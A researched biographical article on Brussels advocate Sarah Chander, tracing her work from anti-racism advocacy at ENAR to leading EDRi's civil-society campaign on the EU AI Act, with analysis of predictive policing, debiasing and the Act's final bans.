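# Sarah Chander: from anti-racism advocacy to EU AI policy and racial-justice organising

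## Early career and the European Network Against Racism, to early 2020

Sarah Chander is a Brussels-based advocate who works on racism, technology and European Union law. She worked first at the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), a pan-European network of anti-racism organisations. In early 2020 she moved to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations and experts defending rights and freedoms online, where she led work on the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence. She now directs the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice (Equinox), which she co-founded. The group is led by people of colour and seeks to influence EU law and policy.

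The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of most EU laws. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each decide what they want to change. Negotiators from all three usually settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and the law passes only if Parliament and Council approve the same text. An advocacy group can answer the Commission's consultations before a draft exists, and later press MEPs to table amendments and governments to take a position. During trilogues, it depends largely on the negotiators for information. ENAR did a lot of this work. It counted 80 advocacy meetings in its *Annual Report 2019* and met more than 60 MEPs in one September week. It also depended on one of the institutions it lobbied, since a Commission equality programme supplied 69% of its income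 that year.

EDRi's *Welcoming our new Senior Policy Advisor Sarah Chander!* (2020) lists Chander's law degree from the University of Warwick, her master's in migration, mobility and development from SOAS in London, a job on youth employment policy in the UK civil service, and activism against immigration detention. She moved into Brussels advocacy at ENAR, which dates her work there from 2016 to 2019. She covered anti-discrimination law, hate crime, racial profiling and diversity, and by 2019 was a Senior Advocacy Officer.

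### Counting minorities in the European Parliament

Much of her public work in 2019 concerned the representation of people of colour in the European Parliament. ENAR ran one study before that year's European elections and another after them, and Chander spoke to the press about both. *Representation of people of colour in EU elections is ‘abysmal’* (Banks, 2019) reported that the first study examined about 6,500 candidates across every member state. ENAR found roughly 190 people of colour, under 3%, and expected only 21 of them to win. Ireland, Greece, Slovakia, Slovenia and Austria had no candidates of colour. Without the British lists, the total number of candidates of colour fell below 150.

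Where voters cannot reorder a party's list, a candidate near the bottom has little chance of being elected, and ENAR noted in its *Election Breakdown* that people of colour rarely stood at the top. Alfiaz Vaiya, who coordinated the Parliament's Anti-Racism and Diversity Intergroup and later co-founded Equinox with Chander, worried that progressive parties were placing minority candidates low because immigration was so divisive.

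After the vote, ENAR counted about 36 MEPs from racial, ethnic or religious minorities out of 751, or 5%, compared with an estimated 10% or more of the EU population. About 30 were people of colour, meaning people whom society treats as non-white and whose origins lie outside Europe. The difference matches the six members of national minorities, such as Hungarians in Romania, whom Banks (2019) listed among the 36 in *EU urged to up its game on tackling racism*. The new Parliament was more diverse than the old one, which had 18 people of colour according to *ENAR denounces under-representation of racial minorities in new Parliament* (Agence Europe, 2019). But Britain had elected seven of the minority members, and ENAR expected Brexit to reduce the number of people of colour from 30 to 24.

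Chander argued that these numbers mattered because a Parliament with few minority members makes policy that reflects minorities less. *Minorities still lack a strong voice in new European Parliament* (Psaledakis, 2019) quotes her argument but also reports a party split that complicates it. Seventeen of the 36 came from left-leaning parties, eight from liberal ones and 11 from the right. ENAR noted that some sat for far-right parties, and its press officer, Georgina Siklossy, said that representation had to come with a commitment to anti-racism. Her position gave headcounts less weight than the publicity around them suggested.

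The counts are also uncertain. Many EU countries and the Commission do not collect official data on race, so whoever does the counting has to judge from the outside who belongs to a minority. For a later ENAR study, *Challenging the Status Quo*, Magazzini, Gnes and colleagues (2024) looked for how MEPs described themselves, using official pages, social media, interviews and Wikipedia entries. They left out national minorities such as Catalans. They also sent every sitting MEP an anonymous survey and got 18 usable replies.

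In the fact sheet that accompanied their recount, Pascoët and Mahmoudi (2024) gave 28 racialised members for 2014 to 2019, where the earlier study had found 18 people of colour, and 37 for 2019 to 2024. ("Racialised people" are those whom a society treats as belonging to a race and disadvantages on that ground.) The recount includes everyone who served at any point in a term, including replacements, which explains some of the difference. Still, it reduces the apparent increase in 2019 from 12 members (18 to 30) to nine (28 to 37). ENAR also applied its 10% benchmark inconsistently, to "people of colour" before the election and to all racial and ethnic minorities after it, though it otherwise kept the two groups apart. Even with these problems, the Parliament's record was poor, because ENAR would have had to overlook 39 members, more than it found, for the total to reach 10% of the 751 seats.

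There was not even a rough count of ethnic minorities among the EU's own staff. The Commission employed more than 33,000 people and published no figures on their ethnicity. Its 2017 diversity strategy targeted women, staff with disabilities, LGBTI people and older staff. In *Is Von der Leyen’s new commission team really ‘as diverse as Europe’?*, Chander told Montalto Monella about the obstacles to getting hired: entry depends on personal networks and on a selective test that is supposed to reward merit, and MEPs tend to hire people who have already worked in the Parliament. She said ENAR suspected that too few people from minorities applied but could not prove it, so she proposed first collecting data to find out where candidates drop out. ENAR also published *A roadmap to racial diversity in EU institutions*, with a target date of 2024, and ran a group for people of colour working in and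 around the institutions.

### The turn to police technology

ENAR's work on technology began with policing. In November 2019, it and the Open Society Justice Initiative published *Data-driven Policing*, by Patrick Williams and Eric Kind (2019). The report surveyed the tools that European police forces were buying or testing, from phone extraction kits and number-plate cameras to predictive policing, which uses data to estimate who will offend or where crime will happen. Williams and Kind drew on published research, official statistics and press reports rather than measurements of their own. They also interviewed members of a 13-person advisory panel about practice in particular countries, and presented their main messages to anti-racist campaigners for comment. The panel included Chander, representing ENAR, and Claire Fernandez of EDRi.

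Their first finding is that new tools most affect the people whom police already stop most. Black people in England and Wales were more than nine times as likely to be stopped and searched, and 66% of Sub-Saharan African respondents in Austria told an EU survey that police had stopped them in the previous five years. It is reasonable to infer that officers with mobile fingerprint scanners will use them most on the groups they stop most, but the forces published no ethnic breakdown of whom they scanned.

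Williams and Kind also found that facial recognition misidentifies women and people from minorities more often, which would lead to more wrongful stops. The study they cite, *Gender Shades*, measured how often commercial software got a person's gender wrong. This is evidence that such software performs unequally on different faces, but classifying gender is a different task from matching a passer-by to a police watch list.

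The third finding, on prediction, gave the report its subtitle about the "hardwiring" of discrimination. Police records show which crimes people reported and where officers went, which is not the same as where crime happened. A model trained on those records sends officers back to the same districts, where they record more incidents, which are then used to train next year's model. Williams and Kind call this a ratchet. They describe a similar problem in a much simpler tool, the Offender Group Reconviction Score, which probation and prison services use to estimate the chance of reoffending. Two of its inputs are age at first sanction, including warnings, and age at first conviction. A teenager in a heavily policed area is more likely to get an early warning, and therefore a higher score, than one who behaves identically elsewhere.

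The mechanism is convincing, but little measurement supports it. Williams and Kind write that research studies found a 30% increase in arrests in racialised communities, but they cite only one article, from an American geography journal. ENAR's press release, *Data-driven policing is leading to racial profiling* (2019), repeated the figure and also attributed it to "research studies". No European country kept a central record of which police forces used predictive tools, so there was little European evidence to compare it with. Some suppliers refused to disclose how their products worked, even to the forces buying them.

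ENAR launched the report in the European Parliament with four MEPs, Alexandra Geese, Brando Benifei, Evin Incir and Cornelia Ernst, and held a workshop for 20 activists from anti-racism and digital rights groups. According to ENAR, the launch led MEPs to acknowledge that race belonged in the discussion of the EU's digital agenda. ENAR did not yet have a legislative demand to present to them. The report's six recommendations were all for campaigners, and included mapping the tools, filing freedom of information requests, finding technical allies and organising. In a board update that December, ENAR (2019) was still exploring whether it could make recommendations to the EU institutions. The same month it held a seminar on AI in recruitment, which connected its new work on AI with its older work on employment.

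### "Data racism"

Chander combined these themes in *Data racism*, an essay on ENAR's blog that was online by 11 March 2020, when EDRi linked to it. She first rejects the idea that discriminatory technology is an American problem and gives European examples. She then defines data racism as covering systems in any field that "either primarily target or disproportionately impact migrants and people of colour".

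The "or" in the definition means that a system can qualify either because the authorities aim it at a group or because its burden falls on that group, whatever anyone intended. Under the second test, the software need not contain a field for race. Chander ties this to structural racism, meaning racial inequality that comes from laws, institutions and accumulated disadvantage, not only from individual prejudice. If housing, schooling and policing already differ by race, a model that uses postcodes or arrest records will reflect those differences. The definition also extends beyond artificial intelligence to shared databases and number-plate cameras.

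Her cases vary a good deal in how much evidence there is of a racial effect. The evidence is most direct for the Gangs Matrix, the London Metropolitan Police's database of suspected gang members, which she gives as an example of predicting individuals' risk. Williams and Kind report figures from Amnesty International: 78% of the people on the Matrix were black, compared with 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence, and 35% of those listed had never committed a serious offence. (Elsewhere in the report they apply the 78% to everyone from a "black minority ethnic background", a wider group for which the comparison with 27% would not hold.) These figures show a disparity in who was listed but less about the software, because police and partner agencies chose the names, without clear criteria, and the automated part was a red, amber or green ranking.

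Chander writes that the Dutch Top 400, which she treats as the same system as Pro-Kid, is meant to infer how likely certain children under 12 are to become criminals. She says that databases like this one and the Matrix overwhelmingly list black and brown men and boys, but she gives no figures for the Dutch one.

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch government system for predicting benefit fraud. According to Chander, the Public Interest Litigation Project persuaded a court that SyRI breached human rights, and the court added that it might also discriminate by socio-economic and migrant status. She supports the second point by noting that the authorities used SyRI mainly in low-income areas where many "non-Western migrants" lived. This shows who faced scrutiny but not whether SyRI flagged migrants more often than neighbours in the same circumstances, although under her definition the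 unequal scrutiny is enough.

Chander describes iBorderCtrl as a project, funded mainly by the Commission, that used facial recognition to judge whether people seeking entry to Europe were telling the truth. She says it raises huge questions about racial bias, but the racial effect is a prediction, and she reports no results. She backs two researchers, Fieke Jansen and Daniel Leufer, who were seeking answers from the Commission.

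In one example, Chander goes further than ENAR's own report, writing that police have used number-plate recognition to track and discriminate against Roma and Traveller communities. In the report, Williams and Kind cite a leaked evaluation in which police in Brandenburg, Germany, gave a search for motorhomes or caravans with Polish plates as an example of what the system could do. The report called this example highly suggestive of a potentially discriminatory focus, and the evaluation supports little more than that.

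Chander's central argument in the essay is that profiling and surveillance are old, but technology makes them appear free of discrimination. She takes the phrase "coded bias and imagined objectivity" from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, and she quotes an argument, recorded by the scholar Didier Bigo, that a computer has no soul and so cannot sort people by skin colour. Nearly the same sentences appear in the foreword to the policing report, under the name of ENAR's chair, Karen Taylor, so it is safer to read this passage as ENAR's shared position. Williams and Kind offer some support for the argument by quoting a senior police officer's view that officers may lack the confidence to question or override an algorithm's recommendation.

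One objection is that software, unlike a police officer's hunch, leaves a record. Williams and Kind partly accept this, and suggest that oversight bodies audit police databases for racial disparity and even audit which records officers search for. But such an audit needs data broken down by race, the same problem ENAR had faced when it tried to count MEPs.

Chander is dissatisfied with the existing remedies, which she lists as fairness, ethics, training and diversity. She had spent the year arguing for diversity in the EU institutions, and she thinks the technology industry's lack of diversity shapes what it builds. But hiring different people does not settle whether anyone should build a given system. To address that question, she borrows a distinction from Nani Jansen Reventlow, then director of the Digital Freedom Fund, between regulating automated decisions to make them fair and drawing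 red lines around uses of AI that should not exist at all. Chander wants a discussion of red lines, and she proposes discrimination as one of them.

This was unfinished as a legislative demand. Discrimination is an effect, and EU law already prohibited it on racial grounds in employment and several other fields. A ban has to name a use, such as predicting which individuals will offend, and the essay describes several without saying which the EU should outlaw. Chander is more specific about allies. She asks anti-racism groups to take up digital security, work with people defending privacy and personal data, and get discrimination onto the agenda of lawyers already challenging state surveillance and large technology companies. On 11 March 2020, EDRi announced that she had joined its Brussels office to work on subjects including AI and discrimination.

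## Joining European Digital Rights and answering the first AI Act draft, 2020 to 2021

Chander was Senior Policy Advisor at EDRi, which listed AI, discrimination, advertising technology and hate speech among her subjects and wanted her to look for links between digital rights and other social issues. Her data racism essay had urged anti-racism groups to work with privacy campaigners, and she now had the task of connecting the two fields from within a digital rights organisation.

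Chander joined EDRi three weeks into a public consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, published on 19 February 2020. The White Paper outlined options for a future law and aimed both to promote the technology and to address its risks. EDRi replied on 4 June and added a longer paper, *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2020), with Chander as lead author. It covered collective harms, democratic oversight and "impermissible" uses, on which EDRi wanted clear legal limits. EDRi announced the paper in *Can the EU make AI “trustworthy”?* (2020), where it said the EU could not.

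In January 2021, while the Commission was still drafting, EDRi and its allies repeated the demand in an open letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021). In EDRi's *Why EU needs to be wary that AI will increase racial profiling* (2021), Chander and the researcher Fieke Jansen later described what 62 organisations wanted to ban. The list included predictive policing, biometric mass surveillance (tracking people in public by their faces or other bodily features) and applications that deepen structural discrimination. Unlike Chander's essay, it named specific uses, although it still defined the last item by its effect.

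A month before the draft appeared, Chander predicted its approach in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an opinion piece for *The Parliament Magazine*. She expected, largely correctly, that the Commission would impose safeguards only on "high-risk" uses and ask for debiasing, meaning technical changes to data or models that are supposed to reduce unequal results between groups. She thought that limiting safeguards to high-risk uses would leave most systems unregulated, and that debiasing rarely prevented discriminatory outcomes.

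### The April 2021 draft

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. Article 5 banned four practices. Two involved influencing people's behaviour, either through techniques that work below their awareness or by exploiting their age or disability. Both bans applied only if the system caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The draft also banned public authorities from "social scoring", meaning rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they had done.

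The fourth ban covered police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watch list. But the draft allowed it where strictly necessary to search for specific victims, such as missing children, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. Police could also use it to find suspects in any offence on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A country had to pass its own law before its police could use these exceptions. A judge or independent authority also had to approve each use, although in an emergency approval could come afterwards.

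The draft allowed high-risk systems that met certain requirements. Some of these systems were safety components in products that already needed an outside inspection, and others were on a list of uses in fields such as education, law enforcement and migration. The European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), gives exam scoring and checking travel documents as examples. The developer, or "provider", had to manage risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people could oversee it. The "user" was the company or authority that deployed the system, not the person it assessed. For most of the listed uses, providers checked their own compliance and registered the system in a public database. Remote biometric identification needed an outside check.

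Lighter duties, mainly to tell people what they were dealing with, applied to chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes, and systems that categorise people by their bodily features. Spam filters and most other software had no new obligations, though companies could adopt voluntary codes.

The Commission wanted to impose costs only where a system was likely to threaten safety or fundamental rights. It had considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI, and argued that the option it chose would keep compliance costs low and avoid slowing adoption. It also wanted to prevent 27 national laws from dividing the EU market. In the Commission's press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager said the rules would intervene "where strictly needed". Most respondents to the White Paper consultation had supported a risk-based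 approach.

The Commission defended self-checks by arguing that the sector was innovative, regulation was at an early stage and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. Authorities could investigate once a system was on the market. A shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase in outside checks, but a weaker one for letting a company certify its own policing software indefinitely.

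### Her objections to the draft

In *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* (2021), an opinion piece for Euronews, Chander called the Commission's draft "a mixed bag" and wrote that it was stronger on fundamental rights than many had expected. She credited the Commission with accepting, by banning some uses of AI, that some were too harmful to allow, but complained that it had banned too few.

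She explained this at more length in an interview with the journalist Angela Chen, *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, which the Heinrich Böll Foundation published that April. The *Green European Journal* republished it in May as *Automating Bias?* (2021). Chander said that many of the uses on the high-risk list should be banned, and gave predictive policing as her main example. Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that some American cities, including Santa Cruz and New Orleans, had already banned predictive policing. It also quoted Chander's view that police would use such systems disproportionately against racialised people.

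She was also worried about software that claims to recognise race, disability or gender identity. The draft mostly just required telling people about it, but she told Computer Weekly that it should be banned (*Europe’s proposed AI regulation falls short on protecting rights*). She did not want to ban every use on the high-risk list, however. She told Chen that she had not researched them all and that safeguards might be enough for some.

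Chander objected to the counter-terrorism exception for facial recognition because European counter-terrorism measures had often led to the over-profiling of Muslims. She also thought the list of serious crimes was far too long, since it ran from murder to "swindling". She did not mention the three-year threshold or the need for approval, which made the exception narrower than the list alone suggests. But these limits governed when police could search and did little to stop them from building the system. Alexandra Geese, one of the MEPs who had hosted ENAR's policing report, told Computer Weekly that police cannot install cameras overnight when a child goes missing, so the equipment has to be there already, and then there is a strong incentive to use it.

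EDRi's *EU’s AI law needs major changes to prevent discrimination and mass surveillance* noted that the ban also did not apply to companies, schools or local governments, or to police who ran recorded footage through the software later.

Chander thought the harm condition was also a loophole. She read it as letting a company exploit someone's age or disability as long as no physical or psychological harm followed, which is a fair reading of the ban on such exploitation. Computer Weekly reported her applying the condition to the prohibited practices in general. That is too broad, because the draft did not attach it to social scoring or facial recognition.

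More broadly, she criticised the draft for governing relations between the companies selling AI and the institutions buying it, while largely ignoring the people on whom the institutions used it. She asked Chen what rights she would have if a system wrongly profiled her. The draft gave people in that position no new way to complain or seek compensation. Providers had to give instructions and performance figures to a system's user, such as a police force, but not to the people it scored. The public database would have been of limited help because it listed products on the market. Chander said people could learn that a predictive policing system was for sale, but not whether the Amsterdam police were using it.

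People affected by these systems also had no formal say in what counted as high-risk. The Commission could add uses to the list within the fields it had already chosen. Chander said this left the decision to an unelected body that did not reflect Europe's population, a complaint that recalls her work at ENAR. Parliament and the Council can normally block such additions, but this does not give the public a direct role.

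The Commission answered that other laws already protected individuals. The draft left data protection and anti-discrimination law in place, and the new documentation was supposed to make those rights easier to enforce. Daniel Leufer, now at the digital rights group Access Now, accepted that people could use data protection law, but told Computer Weekly that this put a heavy burden on them to know their rights. Similarly, Chander wanted bans partly so that a person facing a police force or a large company would not first have to prove that its software had harmed them.

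She suspected that the Commission's own interests explained the weak limits. The Commission had made it an official objective for public authorities to adopt AI, and the EU had spent more than €4 million on iBorderCtrl, the border lie-detection project from her earlier essay. This shows a conflict between promoting AI and limiting its use, but not that the conflict led to any particular exception in the draft.

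### Debiasing and "trustworthy AI"

Article 10 of the draft required training data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". It also required providers to look for possible biases, and let them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct those biases. Chander asked Computer Weekly who would decide what counted as high quality. Police forces trust their own records, so they will regard them as good data. Geese raised a similar question about "representative", since police could answer that their records were representative of crime.

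EDRi commissioned a study of the subject from Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses of Delft University of Technology. The study, *Beyond Debiasing*, appeared in September 2021. Chander gave feedback on it and wrote the foreword, although EDRi stated that the report was not its official position.

Balayn and Gürses argue that EU policymakers misunderstood what debiasing can do. The policy documents concentrated on datasets, but bias can also enter through a model's design or through later changes, such as when another company adapts a model trained on balanced data to a different task. There are also several mathematical definitions of fairness, and a single model cannot satisfy all of them. For example, if recorded reoffending differs between two groups, an imperfect risk score cannot both be equally reliable when it flags someone from either group and produce equal rates of false alarms and missed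 cases. Balayn and Gürses object that a policy of debiasing leaves the provider to choose which kind of equality matters, which gives technology companies the power to decide what counts as discrimination.

They still see a use for debiasing in narrow applications. Chander's foreword emphasises context more. She accepts that bad data causes some harm to marginalised groups, but says most of the harm comes from using AI in societies where discrimination is already structural. She offers no measurement to support "most", and one would be hard to produce.

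She applied the same reasoning to the phrase "trustworthy AI" in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, held during the AI Act negotiations. She called the phrase part of "ethics washing" by large technology companies, because it implies that technology is neutral and needs only a few fixes. In her view, no predictive policing system could be trustworthy, because even one that worked perfectly would just be a "more efficient" instrument of "discrimination and control".

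### What better data could and could not fix

In an invented example, two districts of equal size, North and South, each have 100 offences a month. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol records 5% of the offences in its district. Out of habit, the police send eight to North, where more racialised people live, and two to South, so they record 40 offences in North and ten in South.

A model trained on these records will estimate that 80% of crime happens in North. If the police follow it, they will send eight patrols there again and record the same 40 and ten. Anyone who tests the model against the new records will find it perfectly accurate, even though offending is equal. Collecting more of the same records would not help. This is what Chander and Jansen mean when they write that police data "reflects patterns of policing, not crime".

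Better data can fix this error. Dividing recorded offences by the number of patrols gives five per patrol in both districts, and a good survey of victims would also show that crime was equal. The police could then send five patrols to each district and would record 25 offences in each. Chander told Chen that no technical tweak could stop predictive policing from producing discriminatory results, which is too strong a claim for this error. The correction is much harder in practice, though, because police forces may not keep good patrol logs and many victims never report crimes.

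Suppose instead that 120 offences actually occur in North and 80 in South. An uncorrected model would now make the imbalance worse. With six patrols in North and four in South, the police would record 36 offences in North and 16 in South, so the model would estimate that 69% of crime was in North. If the police moved patrols to match, the next estimate would be 77%. A model using the true figures would keep the patrols at six and four.

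Even then, an offender in North has a 30% chance of entering the police records, compared with 20% for someone who does the same thing in South. People in North who have done nothing wrong also meet more police. None of this is a data error, and whether it counts as discrimination depends largely on one's view of policing. North also has more victims, and someone who believes that patrols prevent crime could see the two extra patrols as a service to them. Chander sees police attention mainly as a source of harm to racialised people, so she thinks a more accurate system would make that harm more efficient. The unequal stop rates in ENAR's report support her concern, but they do not show whether North's residents would be better off with fewer patrols.

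Police also choose which offences to predict. Chander and Jansen note that police tend to use these tools for burglary, theft and "anti-social behaviour", which they say police associate with working-class, migrant and racialised communities. Investigators using a model of tax fraud would look elsewhere, and police cannot decide which crimes deserve attention by improving their burglary data.

The example is about places, but some tools score individuals. The distinction matters in law because European Commission guidance on the final AI Act excludes location-focused prediction from the high-risk category for systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim.

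### The case for measuring bias

Other researchers want more technical work on bias. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on fairness and discrimination law in the AI Act, recommends more specific methods for auditing and testing AI systems. One good reason for this is that critics need measurements too. Chander and Jansen's case against the Gangs Matrix, for example, relies on Amnesty's figures for the share of people on it who were black. Without such figures, a police force can deny that there is a disparity.

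Balayn and Gürses agree with much of this. They recommend that policymakers shift attention from debiasing to independent bias audits, which affected people should be able to trigger. An auditor can conclude that nobody should use a system, whereas a provider that debiases its own product has usually already decided to sell it. Audits need sensitive data, and Balayn and Gürses want strict limits on access to it so that checking for discrimination does not become a reason to watch minorities more closely.

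Deman (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* that the final Act regulates bias as a technical property and is poorly suited to preventing discrimination in the legal sense, which still falls to anti-discrimination law. On this view, reducing bias is worthwhile but cannot prove that a system is lawful or fair.

The benefit of debiasing is clearest in fields like recruitment. An employer with one job and 200 applicants has to reject 199 people with or without software, so a model that makes fewer mistakes about minority candidates can help them directly. Chander's argument against debiasing is strongest where the authorities could choose not to make the prediction, such as when a police force considers scoring children on their risk of future crime.

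## Leading civil society work in the AI Act negotiations, 2021 to 2024

After the Commission published its draft, EDRi coordinated a coalition of organisations that lobbied Parliament and the Council to change it. Chander led EDRi's policy work on the Act throughout the negotiations.

The coalition had no fixed membership. A core of about a dozen groups wrote statements and detailed amendments, then invited others to sign. EDRi and Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice, led the work on predictive policing. The Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) helped write the demands on migration. Seven groups contributed to EDRi's *Prohibit predictive and profiling AI systems in law enforcement and criminal justice* (2022), one of several papers with proposed amendments on a single issue. Equinox puts the coalition at more than 150 organisations on its website,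 which matches the number of signatories to the coalition's largest statements.

Computer Weekly reported that EDRi coordinated the first statement. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that signed a later one, wrote in *Dangerous loophole in the AI Act must be closed to protect rights* that EDRi had coordinated that one too. The statements name the organisations that drafted them but no individuals, so it is impossible to tell which demands Chander wrote. She told the European AI & Society Fund that she spent most of her time working with coalitions on the Act, and described those involved as "a small group of people but pretty mighty".

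### The joint statements

The coalition published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) on 30 November 2021. The signatories gave their number as 114, but EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counted 120 and later letters referred to 123, presumably because organisations kept joining. The signatories included ENAR, Equinox and the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

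They wanted to ban predictive policing, emotion recognition, and profiling in immigration enforcement that restricted the right to asylum or made procedures unfair. They also wanted to extend the ban on remote biometric identification to everyone, not only the police, and to searches of recorded footage. Other demands addressed Chander's complaint that the draft ignored the people on whom institutions used AI. Any organisation using a high-risk system would have to first assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the use in a public database. People would have a right to an explanation, and public interest groups could file complaints.

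Chander had earlier objected to letting the unelected Commission decide which uses to add to the high-risk list. The coalition nevertheless wanted to extend the same procedure to the list of bans, so that new bans would not need a new law.

On 1 March 2022, Fair Trials and EDRi led a joint letter solely about predictive policing, in which the signatories asked for a ban on predictions about both people and places. Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society* reported 38 signatories, and Fair Trials' *EU must ban predictive AI systems in policing and criminal justice* later reported 51.

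Later that year, 11 groups wrote to the Czech government, which was chairing the Council's negotiations. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* reproduces their objections to a national security exemption, less public information about police systems, and a narrower definition of AI, all of which the Council was considering. The groups warned that this definition could exclude SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, because it consisted of a spreadsheet and a script.

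A statement on migration followed in December 2022. Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move* lists 163 organisations, two of them twice, and 29 individuals. They wanted to ban automated risk profiling of migrants, AI "lie detectors", and facial recognition at borders and around detention centres. They also wanted the Act to cover the EU's large migration databases, which the draft mostly exempted.

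Before Parliament's vote in 2023, 75 organisations repeated the main demands in an appeal to MEPs, EDRi's *European Parliament* (2023). As the trilogues began that summer, about 150 organisations signed Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which added demands to remove the Council's national security exemption and to stop companies deciding whether their own systems were high-risk.

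Three more specific appeals came in autumn 2023:

- More than 115 organisations asked negotiators to restore the Commission's original test for high-risk systems, in EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023).
- Access Now's *EU policymakers* called for bans and public oversight of AI in policing, migration and national security. It has 115 signatories. Chander called them all organisations, but about 18 were individuals.
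- More than 60 organisations asked for mandatory rights assessments, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*.

EDRi reported that on 8 December, during the final negotiations, 70 groups and 34 experts sent a last letter urging negotiators not to trade away rights. These totals show that the demands had support well beyond digital rights groups, but they cannot be added together because many organisations signed more than once.

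### Chander's priorities

When the European AI & Society Fund asked Chander for her highest priority, she named the bans on predictive policing and on AI in migration, because racialised people would suffer most from those uses. She was also trying to stop changes that would let companies classify their own systems.

She argued against predictive policing in *Unchecked AI will lead us to a police state*, an opinion piece from autumn 2023. Her main example was the Dutch Top-600, a list meant to identify potential violent criminals. She wrote that an investigation had found Moroccan and Surinamese suspects over-represented on it. But she gave no figures and did not say what the investigators had compared the list with, so it is hard to know how much of the disparity the selection method caused.

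Chander and Alyna Smith of PICUM argued in *As AI Act vote nears* (2023) that the EU protects fundamental rights in its laws and then ignores those laws at its borders. They called this double standard racism. One of their concerns was software that forecasts migration, which border agencies could use to intercept people before they reach a place where they can claim asylum.

In its migration statement, the coalition wanted to ban forecasts when authorities used them to stop people moving, and to treat other forecasts as high-risk, since a wrong estimate can leave a country with too few places for asylum seekers. This distinction makes sense but would be difficult to enforce, because a border agency and a housing department can use the same forecast and a regulator would have to monitor what each does with it.

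Chander and Smith also worried about portable fingerprint and face scanners. Police in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden could fingerprint people during stops to check their immigration status. Because officers often treat skin colour as a clue to that status, Chander and Smith expected more checks to lead to more stops of racialised people, including citizens, though they did not measure this effect. They asked for the scanners to be classed as high-risk but did not ask for a ban on them.

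Her third priority concerned a change to the classification of high-risk systems. The Commission's draft classified every system used for a listed purpose as high-risk, but the new text would let a provider argue that its system did not pose a significant enough risk. In *All eyes on EU* (2023), Chander wrote that companies could not be trusted with this decision because they profit from avoiding the label. Companies do have this incentive, though a list based only on purpose can also cover trivial software, such as a program that tidies the formatting of job applications.

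Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Chander and her EDRi colleague Ella Jakubowska called it "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" in *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), an article for Social Europe. MEPs had voted to ban predictive policing, all live facial recognition in public places and most searches of recorded footage. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition by police, at borders, at work and in education.

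Chander and her co-author criticised Parliament for leaving out bans on discriminatory profiling of migrants and on AI that facilitates illegal pushbacks. MEPs also limited the right to an explanation to high-risk systems and rejected a right for public interest organisations to complain. Parliament did expand the list of high-risk migration systems, as Chander acknowledged in her later article on policing.

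### OpenAI's lobbying

A week after the vote, TIME published documents about OpenAI's contacts with the Commission. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had sent officials a seven-page paper in September 2022. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be high-risk by default. It accepted that people could put GPT-3 to high-risk uses, but said the system was not high-risk "by itself".

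OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It feared that the amendment would inadvertently cover all its general-purpose models, and thought existing duties to label AI content were enough. It also wanted to be able to update systems quickly for safety reasons without a long new assessment, and to exempt some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then review.

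Parliament's text left out the amendment and created a separate category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Their developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material, but would have fewer duties than providers of high-risk systems. OpenAI told TIME it had supported the new category.

Chander reviewed the paper at TIME's request. "They got what they asked for," she said, and accused OpenAI of using arguments about public benefit to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. Her first claim is accurate for the amendment, although TIME called Parliament's text final before the trilogues had taken place. But the documents do not prove that OpenAI caused the change. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar limits, and OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views.

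A reasonable argument for OpenAI's position is that most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless, so lawmakers could place the strict duties on a company that turns the model into, say, a recruitment tool. The coalition objected in its trilogue statement that this would burden smaller companies with duties better suited to the original developer. A recruitment firm, for example, cannot examine training data it does not have. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, and adds further duties for the most powerful models.

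### The coalition's demands and the final Act

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August that year.

The Commission's draft did not ban predictive policing, so the final text moved towards the coalition's position. But Article 5 only bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines require three conditions to be met at once for the ban to apply, which sets a high threshold. A system that also uses other relevant information can avoid the ban and count as high-risk instead. The ban also does not cover predictions about places.

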